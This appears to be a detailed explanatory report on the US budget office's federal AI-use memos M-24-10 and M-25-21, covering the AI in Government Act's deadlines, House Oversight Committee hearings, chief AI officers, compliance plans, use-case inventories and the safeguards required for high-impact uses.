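# The US budget office's rules for federal AI use (M-24-10 and M-25-21) and the House Oversight Committee's scrutiny of them

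## What the AI in Government Act required, and how late the guidance came

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that draws up the president's budget and tells federal agencies how to manage themselves. It issues these instructions in numbered memos, which bind the agencies but not private companies or the public. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued M-24-10, which set the terms on which agencies could use artificial intelligence. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21 and issued a companion memo, M-25-22, on buying AI.

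The AI in Government Act of 2020 (the Act) required OMB to issue a memo on federal AI use, and the House committee that oversees federal management later pressed OMB to produce it. The committee was called Oversight and Accountability in 2023 and 2024 and Oversight and Government Reform from 2025; "Oversight Committee" refers to it under both names. Its subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation held three hearings that bear on the guidance, in September 2023, December 2023 and March 2024, all before the final M-24-10 was issued. Witnesses had no text to discuss at the first hearing and only a draft at the second. The committee returned to the subject in June 2025, two months after the rules changed.

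### What Congress ordered

The Act became law on December 27, 2020, as one title of Public Law 116-260, a very large spending law. Section 104 is the part that concerns OMB's memo, and its official text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code section titled *Responsibility of Director*. The individual duties in section 104 are listed below.

1. The memo must inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage its use.
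2. It must recommend ways to remove barriers to agencies' use of AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security.
3. It must identify best practices for finding, assessing and mitigating discriminatory impact or bias on any ground that federal nondiscrimination law covers, as well as unintended consequences of using AI. These include policies for identifying the data behind the algorithms, both what trained them and what agencies feed them.
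4. It must provide a template for the agency plans in duty 7.
5. OMB must issue a draft for public comment within 180 days of enactment, which means by June 25, 2021.
6. OMB must issue the memo itself within 270 days, by September 23, 2021, in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
7. Within 180 days of the memo, or of any update to it, the head of each agency must send OMB and post online one of two things: a plan to achieve consistency with the memo, or a written determination that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to.
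8. OMB must update the memo within two years of issuing it, and every two years after that for ten years.

In duties 1 to 3, Congress asked OMB only to inform, recommend and identify. Section 104 does not list safeguards that agencies must apply or require them to switch off any system. Duty 7 is firmer, because planning for "consistency" with a memo implies that the memo contains requirements.

The deadlines for duties 7 and 8 also run from the day OMB issues the memo, so a late memo delays the duties that follow it. Had OMB met its deadline, agencies would have had to publish their plans by March 22, 2022, about eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The actual deadline was September 24, 2024. Section 104 sets no penalty for missing a deadline, which left Congress with its ordinary oversight tools.

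### The timeline

| Date | Event | Against the Act's deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2020 | The Act becomes law | Day 0 |
| June 25, 2021 | Draft due | Day 180 |
| September 23, 2021 | Memo due | Day 270 |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| November 1, 2023 | OMB publishes its draft | 859 days late |
| March 28, 2024 | OMB issues M-24-10 | 917 days late |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 | |
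| April 3, 2025 | OMB issues M-25-21 and M-25-22 | 359 days before the first update fell due |

Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, was Biden's main act on the subject. It ran to more than 100 pages. It gave agencies a long list of tasks, many of them about the government's own use of AI, and imposed reporting duties on private companies that build the most powerful models. OMB released its draft guidance two days later. It received 208 written comments between November 2 and December 5, according to its response to them, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

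OMB issued the final memo 150 days after Biden signed the order, exactly on the order's deadline but two and a half years after the statute's deadline.

### Was OMB "more than 2 years" late?

Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the subcommittee, raised the delay on September 14, 2023, before any draft existed. In her opening remarks, she said OMB was "now more than 2 years behind schedule on issuing guidance to agencies," according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). She added that the Office of Personnel Management, which the Act required to count and forecast the government's AI staff, was also more than a year overdue.

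When Mace said the guidance was two years late, the memo was 721 days overdue, nine days short of two years. The draft was 811 days overdue, which is more than two years. The nine-day difference hardly matters, since OMB had published neither document.

With ten seconds left in her question time, Mace asked Arati Prabhakar why the process had stalled and when guidance would appear. Prabhakar directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy, with which the Act told OMB to coordinate. She replied that the guidance was a priority, that OMB was working on it "in a very focused manner", and that "We will get there", but she gave no reason for the delay and no date. OMB, not her office, was responsible for the memo, and no OMB official testified at this hearing or the next two. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), a press summary published the following day, called the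 administration "delinquent" and ended its version of the exchange on Mace's "Two years late?", omitting Prabhakar's last words.

Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the administration but did not mention the missed deadline, in his opening statement or later. He applauded the administration for "proactively taking significant steps to ensure transparency" in government AI. His main example was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles that the White House had released in October 2022. He also cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, though credit for that law belongs to Congress. The blueprint could not substitute for the memo because it was nonbinding and did not require agencies to produce plans.

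OMB perhaps had a small excuse for the delay. The Act became law 24 days before Biden took office, so a new administration inherited the job after the 270-day period had begun. Then in December 2022, the Advancing American AI Act gave OMB more to consider "when developing the guidance", including the recommendations of a national commission on AI and security, the principles in an earlier executive order, and the views of civil rights experts, academics and industry. A drafter could fairly say that the requirements had changed, but the change came 15 months after the memo was due. The new law, which the U.S. Code prints alongside the old one, also left the 270-day deadline as it was. Its wording suggests that Congress knew the guidance was still outstanding and still expected it.

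### The December 2023 hearing on the draft

When the subcommittee met again on December 6, 2023, OMB had published its draft guidance, and the comment period had closed the day before. Five witnesses from outside government testified: Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation; Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor; Kate Goodloe of BSA, which represents business software companies; Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a coalition of technology firms that sell to government; and Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard data scientist invited by the Democrats.

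In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), Mace repeats the charge in a slightly different form, saying that the draft under discussion "was due, by law, from this Administration more than 2 years ago." This time her figure is correct by any way of counting. She cited the delay as a reason to doubt that agencies would carry out the roughly 150 tasks in the new executive order, and called their track record "pretty useless." Her written text, which the committee released as *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023), used the milder "not good."

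Ho was more hopeful. His earlier research had found that agencies applied two previous AI orders inconsistently, but he thought the administration had learned from those problems and had responded with clearer definitions and a designated chief AI officer in charge at each agency.

Connolly did much to create the hearing's reputation for agreement. He asked all five witnesses whether the executive order was "a good start." Hammond, Ho and Chowdhury said yes. The transcript records no answer from Goodloe or Nodurft, but Connolly had the record show that everyone had agreed. His question did not cover OMB's draft, a separate document that the witnesses viewed favorably but with reservations. Ho called the draft "exemplary in spelling out the opportunities and risks of AI" but objected to one of its safeguards. Goodloe thought it was a significant achievement that needed tighter definitions.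 Nodurft was the least comfortable with it and feared it would discourage companies from working with the government.

Nodurft also complained that the comment window was so short that OMB would finish its guidance without the full benefit of industry's knowledge. He welcomed the chance to comment on a draft memo, which he understood to be unusual, but the Act required OMB to offer it (duty 5). Congress had allowed 90 days between the draft and the final memo. OMB took 148, and the public had 34 of those to comment. The draft was already 859 days late, which left OMB poorly placed to offer a longer comment period.

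### The overreach objection

On March 21, 2024, a week before M-24-10 came out, the subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI." Mace, who had criticized the administration the previous September for failing to do what Congress ordered, now criticized it for acting without Congress's authorization.

Criticism focused on the part of Executive Order 14110 that applied to private companies. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large AI models report to the Commerce Department and hand over safety test results. The Act, a Korean War-era law, lets a president secure the supply of goods needed for national defense. In the House Oversight Committee transcript *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave the fullest argument against this use of the law. He argued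 that the Act addresses threats to the country's capacity to supply what defense needs, and that no such threat existed in AI, where the United States led the world. Even if one had existed, he argued, reporting duties would not produce more AI. He also argued that the president could not use an old supply law to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills at the time.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, both free-market research groups, made similar arguments. Mace cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who thought the reporting rules lacked legal authority. The R Street Institute's own account of the day, *Testimony in Review* (2024), lists among the main concerns that the president had made sweeping policy without express authorization from Congress.

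Connolly replied that when one branch of government fails to act, it "creates a vacuum" that the others must fill, and that this Congress was passing almost nothing. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, agreed that the president had used the Defense Production Act because Congress had not legislated.

Very little of this applies to OMB's memo, which directs agencies and affects companies only when they sell to them. Congress had also specifically required the memo and set a deadline for it. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, relied on that requirement when she signed it. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) cites the AI in Government Act first, then the Advancing American AI Act, and then the executive order. Connolly's defense doesn't fit the memo either, because Congress had legislated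 in 2020 and the executive branch had left the vacuum by not issuing the guidance on time.

The critics partly conceded the point. Chilson told the subcommittee that some of the work under the order would be "productive and appropriate," particularly on the government's own use of AI, and Mace welcomed the provisions on the federal AI workforce and on contracting. Nobody criticized the OMB guidance. Only Turner Lee and Connolly mentioned it by name, both in their opening statements. Turner Lee listed it among earlier steps. Connolly quoted witnesses from December to show that Republican invitees had liked the draft, but he presented two of the quotations, both from Ho, as coming from different people.

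A narrower version of the objection remains, though no one at the hearing made it. A strict reader of the Act could say that OMB went further than Congress had asked, because section 104 calls for recommendations and best practices, while M-24-10 "directs agencies" and makes them stop using some kinds of AI if they cannot meet its minimum safeguards. Any answer would have to rest on duty 7, which presumes a memo that agencies can fail to follow, and on the authority OMB and the president already have over agencies. That seems enough to answer the charge that OMB acted without Congress, but not to show that Congress had these particular safeguards in mind.

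### After the change of president

The difference between the order and the memo began to matter in practice in January 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, which removed the basis for companies' reporting duties, but the Act remained in force. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) explains that this order directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit the new policy.

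The result was M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by Young's successor, Russell Vought. It begins with the new president's Executive Order 14179 and its aim of global AI dominance. But it takes the place of the memo that section 104 requires, and a 2026 analysis by the Federation of American Scientists finds elements in it similar to the Biden guidance, so it is sensible to treat it as an update under duty 8. On that reading, OMB was almost a year early, since the first update was due by March 28, 2026. M-25-21 also restarted duty 7, with new agency plans due by September 30, 2025.

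The due date for the next update depends on the starting point for "every 2 years thereafter". The more natural reading is to count in two-year steps from M-24-10, which makes the next update due on March 28, 2028. If the two years start again with each update, it is due on April 3, 2027.

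## Chief AI officers, compliance plans and public inventories

The Act required each agency to publish a plan for following OMB's memo (duty 7), but it did not make anyone responsible for writing the plan or ensuring that it was carried out. In M-24-10, OMB gave those jobs to a new official, backed at large agencies by a board of senior managers. It also required each agency to publish a list of the ways it uses AI. The Trump administration kept all of these requirements in M-25-21, though with different priorities.

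### What M-24-10 set up

Every agency had 60 days, until May 27, 2024, to name a chief AI officer. Biden's executive order had created the position, and M-24-10 set its rank and duties. At the two dozen or so large departments and agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, the officer had to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the government's top tier of managers, or hold an equivalent post. At other agencies, the officer had to be at least a GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale.

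An agency could name an existing official, such as its chief information officer (CIO), as chief AI officer if that person had significant expertise in AI. At CFO Act agencies, however, a primary part of the role had to be AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general."

The memo lists 21 duties for the chief AI officer, which include both promoting AI and policing its use. The officer advises the head of the agency, writes the compliance plan, keeps the inventory, looks for good uses of AI and removes barriers to them. The officer also runs the agency's program for managing AI risks and makes sure that the agency does not use AI that breaks the memo's rules.

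CFO Act agencies also had 60 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary, normally the second-in-command, had to chair it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board had to meet at least twice a year and include the officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, budget, procurement and legal matters, among others. Nodurft, testifying on the November 2023 draft, had asked OMB to rely on processes that agencies already had, and the final memo allowed agencies to use an existing body as the board.

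The compliance plan was due within 180 days, by September 24, 2024, and then every two years until 2036. OMB took this requirement from the Act.

Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 first required agencies to compile an inventory of their uses of AI, and Congress wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act two years later. M-24-10 required agencies to publish the inventory at least once a year and, from 2024, to mark the uses that could affect people's rights or safety. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list individual uses, but M-24-10 called for yearly totals of unlisted uses, such as those at Defense.

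### What M-25-21 kept and changed

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Within 60 days | Within 60 days; agencies could keep the one they had |
| Minimum grade outside CFO Act agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| Governance board at CFO Act agencies | Within 60 days, meeting at least twice a year | Within 90 days, with no set number of meetings |
| Compliance plan | Within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | The same |
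| Public AI strategy at CFO Act agencies | Within 365 days | Within 180 days |
| Use case inventory | At least yearly | At least yearly, with more frequent updates encouraged |

M-24-10 had already required CFO Act agencies to publish an AI strategy covering their most important uses of AI and their plans for staff, data and computing. The strategies were due on March 28, 2025, six days before OMB replaced the memo.

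The lower grade affects only the smaller agencies. It is a little hard to reconcile with both memos' requirement that the officer rank high enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary.

The chief AI officer's job changed more. Vought wants someone to "champion" the agency's AI goals, and the first of the officer's ten duties in M-25-21 is to promote AI adoption. Most of the risk duties survive, but they now focus on high-impact AI, the single category that replaced the two categories in M-24-10. OMB dropped the line that made AI a primary part of the officer's job at CFO Act agencies. It also dropped the officer's duties on equity and the equity official's seat on the board.

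M-25-21 also moves decisions about risk down the hierarchy by requiring agency heads to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess the risks of a particular use and accept them on the agency's behalf. OMB encourages agencies to choose the officials responsible for the results the AI is meant to deliver. Those officials know the program best, and a central office would be slow to review hundreds of uses. But they may also be the people who most want the system running. To guard against this, the memo requires the chief AI officer to set up an independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk, and it lets only that officer waive the safeguards.

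### Where the officer should sit

The subcommittee had discussed the position before either memo came out. At the December 6, 2023 hearing, when the witnesses had only the November draft, Ho urged Congress to give the new officers enough resources and flexibility to make long-term plans and "not just put out fires." Connolly asked to whom they should report. Ho began to describe his research on earlier AI orders, which had found fragmentation inside agencies. Connolly interrupted, saying that "org charts matter," and asked whether the AI officer shouldn't report to the CIO. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Ho answered that it "depends on what kind of resources the CIO has available."

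Connolly told Ho to think about it when he got back to Stanford. Connolly had helped write FITARA, a 2014 law that strengthened the authority of agency CIOs. He said that 24 agencies then had about 250 people with the title of CIO, and that no private company would put up with that. He wanted standard titles with comparable responsibilities, and Ho agreed. Both wanted one person clearly in charge of AI at each agency, but Ho would not commit to placing that person under the CIO.

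Ho was referring to *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), for which Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public records in late 2022 for evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements from the Act, Executive Order 13960 and an earlier Trump order on AI leadership, Executive Order 13859. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. Their detailed count is lower, with 11 requirements implemented, seven missed and 26 that they could not confirm either way. (These add up to 44, and the percentages they give suggest that the 11 should be 12.) The government's record on deadlines was worst for the Act, where it had met none of the four dated requirements.

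Lawrence and colleagues also looked at two duties that fell on individual agencies:

- Executive Order 13859 required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for how they would regulate AI. Only five of 41 had done so, about a year and a half after the deadline. The Energy Department's plan had "None" written in every section.
- Executive Order 13960 required the inventories. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76 percent had no inventory of their own and did not appear in a parent department's. Among 37 large agencies, counted with their sub-agencies, the figure was 57 percent.

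Some of these agencies may have had nothing to report, and one of the study's main criticisms was that the orders were vague about which agencies they covered. The study also listed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership as a cause, which supports Ho's request for resources and for someone in charge. But it did not compare agencies by who reported to whom, so it could not answer Connolly's question.

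Neither final memo answers the question the way Connolly wanted. Both guarantee the chief AI officer access to the deputy secretary and allow the CIO to hold both jobs. They otherwise leave the reporting line to the agency, which is close to Ho's answer of "it depends."

Ho's group later studied how agencies used that freedom. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found 80 publicly named chief AI officers as of October 2024, including one at every CFO Act agency. Of the 80, 89 percent held another senior job, and 29 percent were also the CIO. Only the Justice Department had hired from outside government. In interviews, officers at larger agencies saw benefits in a full-time post, while others thought a small agency might not have enough work for one. Excluding the Defense Department, agencies that asked Congress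 to fund the officer's operation requested an average of $270,000, a small budget for a risk program.

Connolly's concern about too many titles also remains unresolved. Wang and colleagues note that OMB left it unclear whether each sub-agency needs its own chief AI officer. If all 266 agencies and sub-agencies in their survey named one, the government would have more chief AI officers than the number of CIOs Connolly complained about, though they would be spread over more agencies.

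### The plans agencies published

The first round of compliance plans, under M-24-10, went fairly well. All 24 CFO Act agencies published one, 19 by the deadline and the other five within weeks. Of the 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees, only six had published a plan or a declaration that they did not use AI. Wang and colleagues put the combined rate at 86 percent and compare it with the 12 percent that had published plans under Executive Order 13859. Compliance did improve, but probably by less than the difference between those rates, because the earlier figure covered plans for regulating AI and included many small regulators.

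Two-thirds of the 42 plans named barriers to using AI responsibly. The common ones were a lack of money, skilled staff, computing infrastructure and access to good data. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded," and the Treasury complained that federal definitions of AI kept changing.

Agencies published fewer plans in the second round, which were due under M-25-21 on September 30, 2025. Shortly after the deadline, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* counted roughly 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies, some of them small. It found neither document for nine CFO Act agencies and only a strategy for two more, the Agriculture Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so at most 13 of the 24 had published a plan. NASA and the Justice Department cited the government shutdown, but it began on October 1,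 the day after the plans were due. Justice and Defense said they would post theirs later.

The new plans mostly listed the same barriers as the old ones. The Energy Department repeated its 2024 complaints in almost the same words, including one about staff waiting for AI tools to clear FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services. The Transportation Department, which had not identified specific barriers the year before, now blamed "structural impediments to execution" rather than a lack of ideas. FedScoop also noticed that AI.gov no longer listed the chief AI officers.

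A plan is also weak evidence of what an agency has done. All 24 CFO Act agencies referred to a governance body in their 2024 plans. The Small Business Administration is one of them, but Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported that the agency's inspector general had found it still needed an AI governance board. By then, both memos' deadlines for convening a board had passed, the later one by more than a year.

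### What the inventories show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the early AI inventories of 23 civilian CFO Act agencies and told 15 agencies to correct theirs or fill in missing information.

OMB published the newest combined inventory, which covers 2025, on April 14, 2026, after the shutdown had pushed the agencies' own deadline from December 2 to January 28. It lists 3,611 uses, and agencies classed 445 of them (about 12 percent) as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses. About half of all the listed uses, 1,818, were in operation or being tested, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

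Estimates of the growth in federal AI use differ. GovExec reports a 105 percent rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The smaller total is probably an early count that OMB later updated, so 69 percent looks like the better figure. Even that overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the increase, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had changed what it reported, including research projects it had previously left out.

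The list also excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and M-25-21's inventory rules no longer require the yearly totals that M-24-10 did. According to Brookings, the list does not account for AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report common commercial products in consolidated form unless the use was high-impact. As a result, a chatbot open to 10,000 employees may not appear among the 3,611, while a small research project does.

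Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management. Agencies may have done the work without reporting it, but readers can't tell from the inventory.

### Whether the plans meet the Act's requirement

Duty 7 applies to every agency, so the CFO Act agencies' good compliance in 2024 fulfilled only part of it. Almost four weeks after the deadline, Wang and colleagues found a plan or a declaration from 55 of 86 agencies, counting sub-agencies with their parent departments. In the second round, even some of the largest agencies fell short. The 11 CFO Act agencies without a plan missed OMB's deadline, and they also missed one set by Congress if M-25-21 counts as an update to OMB's memo.

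The Act sets few requirements for a plan's content and no test of its quality, so the Energy Department could reuse its old wording and still comply. The inventories cannot make up for a missing plan, because a different law requires them. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) says that publishing the list satisfies section 104(c) and (d) of the Act, but those provisions cover plans and updates to the memo. The Federal Reserve had also published a compliance plan, which is the document the Act requires.

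## Which AI uses need safeguards, and what the safeguards are

The compliance plans and inventories cover all kinds of AI, but the rules that can make an agency switch a system off apply to only about 12 percent of the uses in the 2025 inventory. Each agency decides which of its uses those rules apply to. Under both memos, the decision depends mostly on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for what the agency does.

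### What the memos cover

OMB took its definition of AI from a 2019 defense law because the Act uses the same one. It covers systems that learn from data or perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight. Both memos count even simple systems as AI if they meet the definition, but exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Some commenters on the November 2023 draft wanted the definition to name automated decision-making systems, but OMB refused because some of these systems do not use AI. Neither memo therefore covers a fixed formula that cuts off someone's benefits, even if the effect is serious.

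Both memos also exclude AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Commenters feared that agencies would cite a system's minor security function to exempt AI used in policing and immigration. OMB replied that Biden's executive order required the exclusion and that the law limits which systems qualify. Trump has since revoked the order, but Vought kept the exclusion. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards to any of their AI, though OMB encourages them to.

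### The tests for risky uses

M-24-10 had two categories, and a use could fall into both:

- AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on one of three things: civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; equal opportunities, such as access to housing, credit or jobs; or access to critical government services.
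- AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure (including voting systems), or strategic assets such as classified information.

M-25-21 has one category, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to programs such as education, housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets.

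Merging the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into "high-impact AI" changed less than the new name suggests. The definition no longer mentions the climate, the environment or voting systems. Read literally, it also requires a safety use to have an actual significant effect, whereas a potential effect used to be enough. Neither memo explains how much weight an AI output must carry to be "a principal basis" for a decision. M-25-21 does state that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

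OMB also listed purposes for which it presumes AI is risky. M-24-10 had 14 entries for safety and 14 for rights, and M-25-21 has 15 in all. Both memos list medical diagnosis, facial recognition by law enforcement, immigration risk assessments, eligibility for benefits, and hiring. M-25-21 drops election systems, emotion detection, student monitoring, child custody, and industrial pollution from the list. A use in one of these areas is still high-impact if it meets the general definition.

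The presumption also became weaker. Under M-24-10, it applied if an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" a listed decision. That test was easier to meet than the definition, so the presumption covered doubtful cases, and the agency had to explain why those cases did not qualify. Under M-25-21, it applies only if the AI is already a principal basis for the decision, which is usually the point in dispute.

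M-25-21 also makes it easier to decide that a listed use does not need the safeguards. M-24-10 reserved this decision for the chief AI officer, who had to assess the risks of the particular system in context and report to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The officer can overrule it at any time and must show it to OMB on request. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each decision and the reasons for it.

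### The safeguards side by side

| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data quality; no use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, data, effects on rights, and costs; signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | By an office that did not help develop the AI | By a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the AI |
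| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Staff training | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes, with a fail-safe where people cannot step in at once | Yes, with a fail-safe when practicable |
| Notice that AI is in use | Yes, for people it is likely to affect | No |
| Notice of a decision against someone | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No |
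| Discrimination testing | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No separate test |
| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Opting out | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public feedback | Consultation with affected communities, for rights-impacting AI | An option to submit feedback, where appropriate |

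Of the safeguards M-25-21 dropped, notice may matter most to the public. Under M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when AI played a part in a service and was likely to affect them. It had to tell them again if the AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. Other laws may still require agencies to tell people about the decision, but not necessarily about the AI's part in it. M-25-21 keeps the right to appeal, but people who don't know that AI was involved will find it harder to challenge what it did.

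M-25-21 also requires less testing for discrimination. M-24-10 required agencies to compare how a system performed across demographic groups and to check whether other data, such as a home address, could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Agencies had to reduce harmful disparities, and to stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Under M-25-21, agencies must describe any data about protected groups, plan how to reduce expected harms such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for breaches of civil rights law. They could easily miss a breach, because they do not have to compare results across groups.

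M-25-21 is broader in one respect, because it extends appeals and public feedback from rights-impacting AI to safety uses as well.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Under both memos, the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. In the draft the White House published in November 2023, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI. Some commenters wanted time limits, and others wanted no waivers at all. OMB decided to require a yearly review and a public summary of each waiver, and M-25-21 keeps both requirements.

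M-25-21 added an exemption for pilots. M-24-10 had exempted controlled tests and the evaluation of products before purchase, but not trials on real cases. The new exemption has four conditions: the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can choose whether to take part when possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so the chief AI officer's certification is the main control.

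An agency must stop any AI use that lacks a required safeguard and has no waiver or exemption. One commenter on the draft doubted that OMB had the authority to order this, and a strict reading of the Act raises the same doubt. OMB cited both the Act and the Advancing American AI Act, as well as its older power to set binding policy on federal information technology. It declined to commit to withholding money from agencies that fail to comply.

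### What the witnesses wanted changed

At the December 6, 2023 hearing, four of the five witnesses, commenting on the November draft, asked for specific changes. OMB's March 2024 response to written comments is organized by theme and covers most of the same points.

Goodloe objected that the definitions were so broad that two agencies could reach "two different conclusions" about one system, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. Commenters who shared this concern proposed a closed list of risky uses, or tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB adjusted the definitions and lists but rejected both proposals because risk depends on context. It noted elsewhere that a text-summarizing program needs different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications. This is a fair answer when two agencies use the same product for different purposes,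 but it doesn't resolve cases where the purpose is the same. The final memo still left each agency to decide for itself.

Nodurft wanted OMB to make it clearer which AI uses would trigger safeguards. The draft's lists covered AI that could "control or meaningfully influence" a decision, and he asked OMB to define what made an impact meaningful. OMB replaced "meaningfully" with "significantly," which sounds stricter but is no better defined. He also suggested tying safety-impacting AI to harms like death or serious physical injury. The final M-24-10 still included mental health, harassment and the environment. M-25-21 mentions none of these, so it is closer to what he wanted.

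Nodurft asked OMB to exempt some cybersecurity tools from the safeguards, but the final M-24-10 waived only the opt-out requirement, and only for AI used solely to deal with cybersecurity incidents. He also asked OMB to accept summaries of a vendor's training data in place of the data itself. OMB replied that agencies could rely on "sufficient descriptive information," a phrase already in the draft.

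Ho criticized the proposal to let everyone opt out of AI in favor of human review. He said the Postal Service has used AI to read handwritten zip codes since 1965, and that an opt-out would mean hiring thousands of people to read digits. The criticism was a little unfair, because the draft required an opt-out only "where practicable" and only for rights-impacting AI, which is unlikely to include a machine that reads zip codes.

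Ho's better argument was that people make mistakes too. He said that 44 percent of denials in SNAP, the federal food aid program, are inaccurate. The final M-24-10 let a chief AI officer waive the requirement to let people opt out of AI in favor of a human if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering it would cause the agency undue hardship. It also made exceptions for fraud detection and criminal investigations. M-25-21 dropped the opt-out requirement except in pilots, which goes further than Ho had asked.

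Chowdhury wanted agencies to show that an AI system performs better than "an equal investment in improving the current system." Commenters made a similar request, and OMB answered that the draft already told agencies to decide on evidence whether AI suited a task. The final memo is somewhat stricter than the draft. It asked agencies that could not measure the benefits to show that AI was better suited than the alternatives, where the draft had asked them to show only that it was "a good fit." M-25-21 requires every impact assessment to compare the expected benefit with existing agency processes and to include a summary of costs. Neither memo requires agencies to compare AI with the existing process as it would be if they spent the same money on improving it, as Chowdhury proposed.

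### A tool that scores job applicants

Suppose 900 people apply for a federal job. An AI tool scores the applications, and a personnel officer reads the 20 with the highest scores and chooses one.

Under M-24-10, the tool would be presumed rights-impacting, because the memo's list of such uses included pre-employment screening and the scores clearly influence who gets the job. Unless the chief AI officer determined that it was not, the agency would have to check whether the tool worked worse for some groups, tell applicants about it, and notify those rejected because of it. Where practicable, the agency would also have to offer them an appeal and the option of a human reader instead.

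M-25-21 still includes screening for federal jobs among the uses that need safeguards, but only when the AI tool's score is a principal basis for the decision. The agency must then test, assess and monitor the tool and offer an appeal when appropriate, though it does not have to tell applicants that the tool exists.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, published its interpretation of the rules, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, on August 27, 2026. It noted that not every use of AI in hiring is presumed to be high-impact, and that high-impact uses need either the safeguards or a waiver. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM concluded that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates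 the logic and adopts the result has given the decision its own justification. It added that human oversight alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category.

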